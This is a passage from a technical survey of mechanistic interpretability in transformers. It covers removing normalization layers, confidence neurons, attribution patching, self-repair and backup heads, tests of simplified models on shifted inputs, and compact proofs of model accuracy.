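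The extreme losses seem to depend on how one removes normalization. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the divisors together instead of replacing them one by one. During training, each layer mixes the normalized vector with a fixed rescaling of the raw one, and the share of the normalized vector falls smoothly to zero. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalization has a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile, 0.18 nats above the fine-tuned control. On OpenWebText, it does slightly worse than the model with the extreme losses.

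### Neurons that control confidence

The component $(0,6)$ in the earlier table resembles neurons found in real models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. Training usually penalizes large weights, so those that remain probably do something useful.

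In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost nothing, and these neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. When such a neuron fires, it makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all logits shrink together. The most probable token usually stays the same, but its probability falls.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean, once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen. (They call only the frozen version the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues let the final divisor respond.) They then computed

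$$1-\frac{\text{average change in loss with the divisor frozen}}{\text{average change in loss with the divisor free}},$$

which estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through normalization. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons it made a large one, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained. Similar neurons appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They also lower the model's confidence when it continues repeated text, which limits the damage if the repetition breaks off. Direct logit attribution would miss nearly all of this.

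The confidence neurons stop working once normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing it. Their weights were still large and still pointed mostly into the ignored dimensions. In the original model, mean-ablating all three neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, the ablation changed neither, although the weights alone would suggest that the mechanism had survived.

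This weakens a later result about chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that confidence neurons overlap heavily between base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. The study identified and compared the neurons by their weights. Neurons with the same weights could still fire at different times or have different effects, so an ablation would be a better test.

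### Overconfidence and the final divisor

GPT-2 Medium became more confident without normalization. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. Some of this change may come from fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original model, which was not fine-tuned. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and the model without normalization was slightly less confident than the fine-tuned control. Ablating confidence neurons in the original XL model also shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the shift in the smaller models.

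The disappearance of the confidence neurons doesn't fully explain why removing normalization increases the loss. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control made its entropy match that of the model without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

Kanavalau and colleagues identify another possible source of overconfidence. With a final normalization layer, lengthening the last vector $h$ has no effect on the logits, so training has no direct incentive to lengthen it. Without that layer, if the correct token has probability $p$ and its logit leads the runner-up by $m>0$, the loss $\ell$ satisfies

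$$\nabla_h \ell\cdot h\le-(1-p)\,m<0 .$$

Making $h$ longer therefore lowers the loss whenever the model is already right, and training tends to make the logits larger. In their experiments, the logits grew rapidly unless a penalty kept the length of $h$ near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only makes the lengths similar across positions, so the overall scale can still drift.

### The first token

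In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token position is nearly ten times as long as the others. Its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but stays between about 300 and 500 when normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues saw this difference even in runs without the penalty on uneven lengths. Yet removing normalization lowered the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token only from 55% to 45%. These heads, called attention sinks, often attend to the first token regardless of its meaning, and most of them evidently don't depend on its vector being so long.

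Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, reached a similar conclusion about the Llama and Qwen families, which use RMSNorm. In these models, one or two early blocks write enormous values into a few dimensions at a few tokens, and late blocks cancel them. At those tokens, normalization makes the input to every block in between nearly constant. For example, it divides the vector $(1000,3,-2,5)$ by about 500, giving $(2,\,0.006,\,-0.004,\,0.01)$, so changing the three small entries would hardly affect the result. The model can use this near-constant vector like an extra parameter, and the vector is a convenient target for attention sinks. By changing where normalization takes place, Sun and colleagues could suppress the enormous values without losing the sinks or hurting performance.

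Freezing the divisor would give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of the block that writes the 1,000. Without that entry, the real divisor would fall from 500 to about 3, so the other entries would reach the next block about 160 times larger, while the frozen model would leave them tiny.

The enormous values may also serve a purpose during training, which studying only the finished model could not reveal. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that these values regulate the large gradients that build up at attention sinks, and that long vectors have only a limited direct role when a model with normalization runs.

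### The prediction that failed

Many researchers expected a model without normalization to be easier to study with attribution patching. Activation patching copies in an activation from another prompt, as counterfactual ablation does, and needs a new run for every activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these changes at once from the gradient:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

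where $f$ is the output measure and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate works well for single heads but badly for the whole residual stream, and Nanda put much of the blame on LayerNorm.

Normalization cancels any change in length, so the gradient doesn't capture the part of a change that points along the current stream. Suppose patching turns the final stream from $(7,1)$ into $(1,7)$, and the logit is the first normalized entry. The divisor is 5 in both cases, so the logit changes by $-6/5=-1.2$. The gradient keeps only the part of the change perpendicular to $(7,1)$, which is $(-0.96,6.72)$, and predicts a change of $-0.19$. Treating the divisor as a constant gives the right answer here. Nanda suggested doing so, but thought it was principled only if the model doesn't use normalization for meaningful computation.

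Baroni and colleagues tested the prediction that removing normalization makes attribution patching more accurate. They patched the residual stream before every block on 480 IOI prompts. Attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 Small without normalization than in the fine-tuned control, with an average improvement of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Most of the error must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, at least on this task.

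A method that freezes several of those steps as well does much better. *RelP* (2025), by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, runs the model normally but treats normalization divisors, attention patterns and part of each neuron's activation function as constants when computing the gradient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006, under ordinary attribution patching, to 0.956. RelP also beat attribution patching on Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. Because it freezes all these parts at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from freezing the divisors. But the results show that a frozen model can predict the effect of a large intervention better than the exact gradient, which is reliable only for small changes.

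### RMSNorm and newer models

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which makes it a poor guide to current architectures. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most language models released with open weights since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The division is the same as in LayerNorm, so the formulas for direct logit attribution still apply, but the size of the error may differ from that in GPT-2.

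The direct evidence on removing RMSNorm comes from much smaller models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories and gradually removed the normalization during training. The loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% when they removed it everywhere except before the unembedding, and by 0.8% to 1.8% when they removed it there too. They caution that they did not test models with the enormous activations that occur in larger language models, which is where a constant divisor is most likely to fail.

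Some newer models have more divisors to freeze. Many normalize queries and keys, and *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that this discards their lengths. A longer key can then no longer attract more attention. Freezing the whole attention pattern covers these divisors, but splitting an attention score into pairs of features requires freezing them separately. Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of each block, so a head's contribution depends on the outputs of the other heads in its layer even before it is added to the residual stream.

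Comparing architectures can help test what normalization does. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* examines whether RMSNorm causes layers to partly undo what the previous layer wrote. The pattern also appears in OLMo 2, which drops the usual normalization of block inputs, so normalizing block inputs can't be the main cause.

### What a retrained model is evidence for

Heimersheim inferred from the first successful removal that freezing divisors "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their experiments are good evidence that a model close to GPT-2 can predict ordinary text almost as well without normalization. They don't establish whether the original GPT-2 uses normalization, and the confidence neurons show that it does. Fine-tuning disabled that mechanism, but the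 average loss barely changed.

The fast adaptation is some evidence that GPT-2 doesn't rely on normalization for a large and intricate part of its computation, because 300 steps of fine-tuning would probably not be enough to rebuild that part elsewhere. But normalization could still support many mechanisms that matter only occasionally, since losing them might raise the average loss by only a few hundredths of a nat. The model's collapse without fine-tuning isn't strong evidence of a larger role for normalization, because a single scaling constant can't suit both the first token and the rest. The collapse shows that the model needs its vectors rescaled, but normalization may do little else.

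Retraining a model without a component is more informative when the model fails to recover its performance. If it fails despite ample training, the component probably does something that the rest of the network can't easily replace. Recovery is ambiguous, because the component may have been doing nothing or the model may have learned a substitute. The same ambiguity affects the transformers trained without query weights and the models retrained to attend sparsely.

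Heimersheim acknowledges that nobody knows how well findings from a model without normalization transfer to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one as a stand-in. Comparing mechanisms before and after retraining can help answer this question, as the ablations of confidence neurons did. A researcher who finds a circuit in the retrained model can run the same ablations in the original with its divisors free to change. If the effects match, they are evidence for the circuit in both models.

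## When the rest of the model compensates

An ablation measures a component's total effect, which includes any changes in the rest of the model's behavior when the component is removed. Those changes can cancel the damage. Even if ablating each of ten components separately leaves the loss unchanged, all ten may contribute to the intact model's output, and an explanation may not be able to leave them all out.

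In this example, component B comes after component A and can read A's output. The table gives the model's output under three arrangements.

| | Shared work: both write 1, and a later step caps the total at 1 | Backup: B writes 1 only if A writes nothing | Erasure: A writes 1, and B reads it and writes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B ablated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
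| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated, B frozen at its normal output | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating A alone changes nothing in any column. Under shared work and backup, either component is enough on its own, so the effect disappears only when both are ablated. Freezing B distinguishes these two cases, because a frozen B can't take over for A. Under erasure, A's output never reaches the answer, and the model's output changes only when B is ablated or frozen.

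### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first observed this backup behavior in the IOI task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found three heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Mean-ablating all three of these "name movers" at once reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the right name. The paper selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy the wrong name.

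A test that keeps only the proposed circuit can overlook such heads. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no backup heads and none of the heads that lower the right name's logit. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, while the more complete circuit missed it by 0.46. But without the name movers, the simpler circuit fails and the model does not. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit $C$, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model $M$ should leave their average logit differences $F$ close together:

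$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\approx 0$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the worst case. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. So even the circuit with backup heads is incomplete.

### The hydra effect

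Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top token's logit with the change in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct effect implies, although one would expect it to do more because it can also disrupt later computation.

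When a middle layer was ablated, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if an attention layer directly adds 2 to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by about 0.6. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In several examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. At layer 23, however, almost all of the response came from MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less, which is closer to erasure than to backup.

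*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this reading to self-repair in general, arguing that later components often exert a fixed opposition in the intact model, which ablation merely releases. Earlier researchers found compensating components by ablating first and then looking for whatever changed. This method can't distinguish a released opposition from a component taking over the ablated component's role.

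Both responses can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more and more, and the heads that suppress copying lost almost all of their effect. The model can compensate by dropping this suppression only once, so later removals should do more damage than earlier ones. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads produced little response in the backup heads, so the loss of that direct input can't be what activates them.

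### How much of the repair is normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation on ordinary text. They resampled the outputs of single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, and defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, with the final normalization divisor frozen. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

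Many late heads showed self-repair, even heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads. Their self-repair comes from the same shift in the normalization divisor that makes direct logit attribution inaccurate.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head lowers the divisor from 5 to 4.9. The logit would fall to 14.5 with the old divisor, but with the new one it falls only to 14.80, a drop of 0.20. The 2% change in the divisor offsets about 60% of the head's direct effect.

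The divisor tends to fall because the output of a head that promotes the correct token usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

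They estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate the average. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, if normalization restores 0.15, that is 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

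Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally oppose the head. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The most responsive neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so freezing a short fixed list of neurons won't stop the repair. The amount of repair also varies widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeds the head's direct effect, so ablating a useful head raises the correct logit.

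Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one signals that the task is done. This could explain why a head starts copying names, which normalization can't. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. This supports the idea that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, although the experiment also removes everything else the model computes between the name movers and the backups.

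### Redundancy inside the softmax

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found in *GIM* that compensation within a single attention head can make its scores look less important than they are. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so that it outputs 1. If we remove the first token's score before the softmax, the second token receives all the attention and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. If we remove both, attention moves to the third token and the output falls to 0. This is the shared-work arrangement from the table, with the softmax in place of the cap.

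Gradients miss these scores too. Write $s_j$ for the attention weight of token $j$, $a_j$ for its score, and $g_j$ for the sensitivity of the model's output $z$ to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k s_k\,g_k\Big).$$

In the example, $g_j$ is 1 for both attended tokens, and so is the weighted average, which makes the gradient zero.

Edin and colleagues tested this in several models, including Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task. They selected cases where several tokens contributed to a head's output, then ablated the two largest scores separately and together. They estimated the effect at the head itself to exclude compensation by later components. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. Because they selected the cases, this doesn't show how common the problem is across all attention.

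Edin and colleagues' method for assigning credit, GIM, runs the model normally but computes gradients as if the softmax had spread attention more evenly. For attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, this raises the third token's weight in the gradient calculation from 0.3% to 4%, and the gradients of the first two scores grow severalfold. GIM also freezes normalization divisors and splits credit between quantities the model multiplies together. It identified influential tokens better than other gradient methods in most combinations of seven models and six datasets. The researchers caution that the softmax change may help for reasons unrelated to self-repair, and it sometimes made the results worse in one Qwen model.

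They also use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to address whether a redundant component deserves credit. If two soldiers fire fatal shots at the same moment, both are responsible, although neither shot was necessary. By contrast, a backup that becomes active only after an ablation deserves no credit for the normal run. This is a sensible rule for explaining what a model did, but someone who plans to remove a component still needs to know about its backups.

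Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads in the "Sally" experiment once they froze the other heads' attention patterns. A hydra effect among attention patterns would explain this. Freezing stops the other heads from starting to attend to "Sally" but preserves any attention they already gave it, so the comparison reveals new compensation rather than existing redundancy.

### Components that cancel each other

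Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) documented erasure in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remains in the residual stream $a$ by computing $a\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$. For one first-layer head, this ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers subtracted the first-layer head's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to that output.

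Direct logit attribution attributes an effect to the first head that the six erasing heads largely undo, and it attributes a separate, opposite effect to the erasing heads. Across a sample of predictions, the two attributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts that exploit this error. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The first-layer head's attribution favours "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, so the head can't have used the sentence to choose the word. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other heads.

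This is one head in one small model, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds a similar pattern in five of seven larger model families. The vectors that adjacent layers write have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output made some early layers write in the removed output's direction instead, which resembles self-repair. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

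Cancellation is especially harmful to attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many replacements from one gradient. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025 and the component looks negligible.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, reduce this problem by repeating the estimate once for each layer $\ell$, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. For a model with $L$ layers, they combine the resulting estimates $\hat I_\ell$ as

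$$\hat c=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat I_\ell| .$$

If the example model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them, this gives 0.93, which is too high but large enough to be noticed. The method needs one extra backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, it recovered three neurons that the ordinary estimate had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The method helps less with averages over many prompts, because the cancellation usually differs from prompt to prompt.

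### Three checks, and what they miss

Comparing direct with total effects is the check that takes the least compute. One run gives the direct effects of all components, while total effects need a separate run for each component, or 156 runs per prompt for the heads and MLPs of the smallest GPT-2. A large direct effect with a small total effect indicates compensation or erasure, but doesn't distinguish between them. Components that act only through later ones, including everything before the final token position, have no direct effect, so the comparison misses redundancy among them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* says the usual measurements become less reliable further from the unembedding, and gives this as the reason all known compensating components are in late layers.

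The next check is to ablate components in pairs and groups. If $E$ is the damage from an ablation, the interaction between A and B is

$$E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B).$$

It is positive when either component can replace the other, and negative when both are needed in sequence. It is also positive in the erasure example, because removing B alone improves the output, so one should report all three terms. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even testing every triple may not be enough, since removing all three name movers caused only a 5% drop. But someone who wants to leave a particular set of components out of an explanation can test that omission by ablating the whole set once, without searching through combinations.

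Ablating a large group of heads requires a control, because removing many heads may break a model regardless of what they do. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) associates a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads with induction. Ablating this group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from seeing repeated text, while ablating equally many of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. The result locates the ability within the group but does not show which of the 443 heads can replace one another. The paper also reports extreme compensation for induction heads in the larger GPT-2 models, although Rushing and Nanda had the impression that such heads are not repaired.

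Searching with random groups takes less compute. Kramár and colleagues replace each component with probability $p$ and compare the average effect when a component A is in the group with the average when it isn't. If effects are additive, the difference is A's own effect. Interactions bias this estimate, but the bias helps find backups. If either of two heads is enough, ablating head A alone gives an effect of 0, while random groups with $p=0.1$ give 0.1 of the full damage. The signal shrinks quickly as redundancy grows. If A has three substitutes, all three must be in the group with it, which happens in one in a thousand of the groups that contain A.

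The last check is to run the same ablation twice, first with later parts frozen and then with them free. Freezing each group takes only one more run, using activations saved from the intact model. Freezing the final divisor isolates repair by normalization, and freezing attention patterns isolates repair by heads that attend elsewhere. If the damage is much larger with a group frozen, that group was compensating. When several groups compensate, their apparent shares can depend on the order of freezing. The frozen run also combines activations that may never occur together, so part of the damage may come from the mismatch. Freezing can't reveal work that components already fully shared before the ablation, as in the first column of the table, because the remaining component doesn't have to change.

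## Testing beyond the sampled data: shifted inputs and proofs

If a simplified model gives the same answer as the original on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. But we have learned nothing about inputs that the source never produces, and a researcher who wants to forecast a model's failures may care most about those. Researchers can test the simplification on inputs that differ from the sample in a known way or, more strictly, prove something about every possible input.

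### Brackets with unfamiliar structure

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on the kind of nested brackets that Wen and colleagues studied, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the models seemed to find the most recent unclosed bracket in two steps. The first layer's head attends broadly, with values of opposite sign for opening and closing brackets, so its output indicates the nesting depth. The second layer's head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

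Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head's attention in three ways. They projected its keys and queries onto a few main directions, which they found by a singular value decomposition of data from 1,000 training sequences. They replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres. They also tried one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The table compares projection and one-hot attention with the original model. Clustering gave much the same results as projection.

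| Test sentences | Original model | Keys and queries projected onto a few directions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket structures from training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Four directions give nearly 100% the same predictions | Matches the original |
| New structures, same maximum depth | Almost perfect | Differs considerably from the original | Matches the original |
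| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accurate | With eight directions, does poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeds | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The projected keys and queries still encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. When the simplified head chose the wrong bracket, that bracket's depth usually differed from the right one's by an even number of levels. This coarse signal may be enough to pick the right bracket in a short sentence with few competing brackets, but not in a longer one.

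The middle row is less of a test on unfamiliar data than it seems. The sentences with familiar structures had at most 30 tokens, far fewer than typical training sentences. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results almost matched those for long sentences with new structures. An ordinary random sample would therefore have revealed the gap. The directions were fitted to training sequences, so the gap can't come from fitting them to the wrong kind of data. A more likely cause, which Friedman and colleagues also suggest, is that a direction can account for little of the variance and still matter for the answer.

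The test with deeper nesting does shift the inputs, and on it one-hot attention errs in the opposite direction. The original model often gives the right bracket the largest weight but spreads too much weight over the others. Suppose the right bracket's score is 3 higher than every other score. With 10 other brackets, it receives 67% of the attention, but with 30 it receives only 40%, and the others together can outweigh it. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. A researcher who relied on this simplification would expect the model to handle deep nesting better than it does. One-hot attention passed the test on new structures, so passing one kind of shifted test doesn't guarantee passing another.

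### Code in other languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then simplified one attention head at a time by projecting its keys and queries. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

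The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. One head stood out because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. This head behaves like an induction head, so the reduced version underestimates how well the model's copying carries over to new languages. These models are small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

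A drop in faithfulness on shifted inputs should be compared with ordinary sampling variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task remains faithful on another. It sets a noise floor by estimating how much two scores for the same circuit on the same variant can differ through resampling alone. For sequence-completion tasks, the floor was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points. In one other case it was about 122 points, because the full model performed hardly better than an empty circuit and the faithfulness score divides by that difference.

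*How far can observation take us* recommends starting with small shifts, by checking whether a circuit's explanation still holds when a little noise is added to the standard inputs.

### Replacements that find their own shortcut

Friedman and colleagues removed detail from a trained model. A trained replacement can also add something that the original never had. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this for a transcoder that stands in for a single layer. The original layer computes absolute values with two neurons per coordinate:

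$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra unit that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. Training rewards the transcoder for using few units, and on $p$ this one unit can replace three. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized a point that the layer had not.

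Average error hardly reveals the difference. Suppose the extra unit outputs $(1,1,1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ on the first three coordinates and no other unit fires near $p$. At $p$ the output is exactly right. If $x_1$ drops to 0.9, the original outputs $(0.9,1,1)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. The Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities of each output to each input, shows the error even at $p$:

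$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which takes little compute to estimate by multiplying both by random vectors. The memorizing unit disappeared, although some of the remaining units were still slightly off. However, a transcoder might satisfy the penalty with units that have large weights but barely fire. In real models, superposition probably blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Olah presents these ideas as preliminary, with low confidence.

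Another distortion appears when a replacement can skip layers. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same behaviour. Suppose the first layer computes "a and b" and the second combines the result with c. A transcoder unit in the first layer could detect all three inputs at once and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. Its predictions would be right on all eight inputs, so only an intervention on the intermediate step could expose the error.

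The problem also appears in models designed for interpretability. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates a 2025 method that trains transformers with mostly zero weights and prunes them to small circuits for narrow tasks. The paper presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations.

### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Testing on any set of inputs, shifted or not, leaves other inputs untested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a model answers correctly. Their models take four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They are one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP or normalization. The 151 trained models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

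Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues propose that a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. They compare such a proof to an ablation with the most harmful substitute, because the proof must hold for the worst values that the unexplained parts of the model could take.

The explanation here is that the attention score rises almost linearly with the size of a number, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. Token positions and the direct path around the head contribute little.

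The first proof uses the exact split into paths and a property of softmax. Fix the correct answer and one wrong answer. Let $v_j$ be the amount by which the OV output from position $j$ favours the correct answer, $d$ the amount from the direct path, and $s_j$ the attention score. Ignoring positional effects, the correct answer's lead satisfies

$$\text{lead}\times\sum_j e^{s_j}=\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(v_j+d).$$

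Each position adds its own term to the right-hand side. If we keep a sequence's largest number and its last number, which determines the query, and replace the others with copies of whichever has the lowest term, the right-hand side can only fall. A model that is correct on all these simpler sequences is therefore correct on the original. The proof needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, of which there are roughly $64^3$ kinds, assuming the worst order for each. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input.

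### Shorter proofs give looser bounds

Shorter proofs involve only two numbers at a time and rely on more of the explanation. Because attention rises with size, numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, so a proof can use the same worst-case bound for all their outputs. Sequences in which another number comes too close to the maximum are counted as errors. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these made up about 6.9% of sequences.

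| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking a shared term | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, without multiplying out the query and key matrices | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The third and fourth rows differ in a single step. Suppose one part of a sum contributes $k$ and another contributes $-k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the separate worst cases gives $0-10=-10$. The proof avoids this loss if it moves the shared term into one part before taking the worst case. Accounting for which terms vary together doubled the bound without adding much work.

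Among proofs of the same length, better explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some proofs approximate the table of attention scores by one main pattern, a matrix of rank one. The closer a model's table was to rank one, the higher the accuracy these proofs could guarantee. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. Comparing different kinds of proof would misleadingly suggest the opposite, because proofs that use more of the explanation are also shorter and therefore looser.

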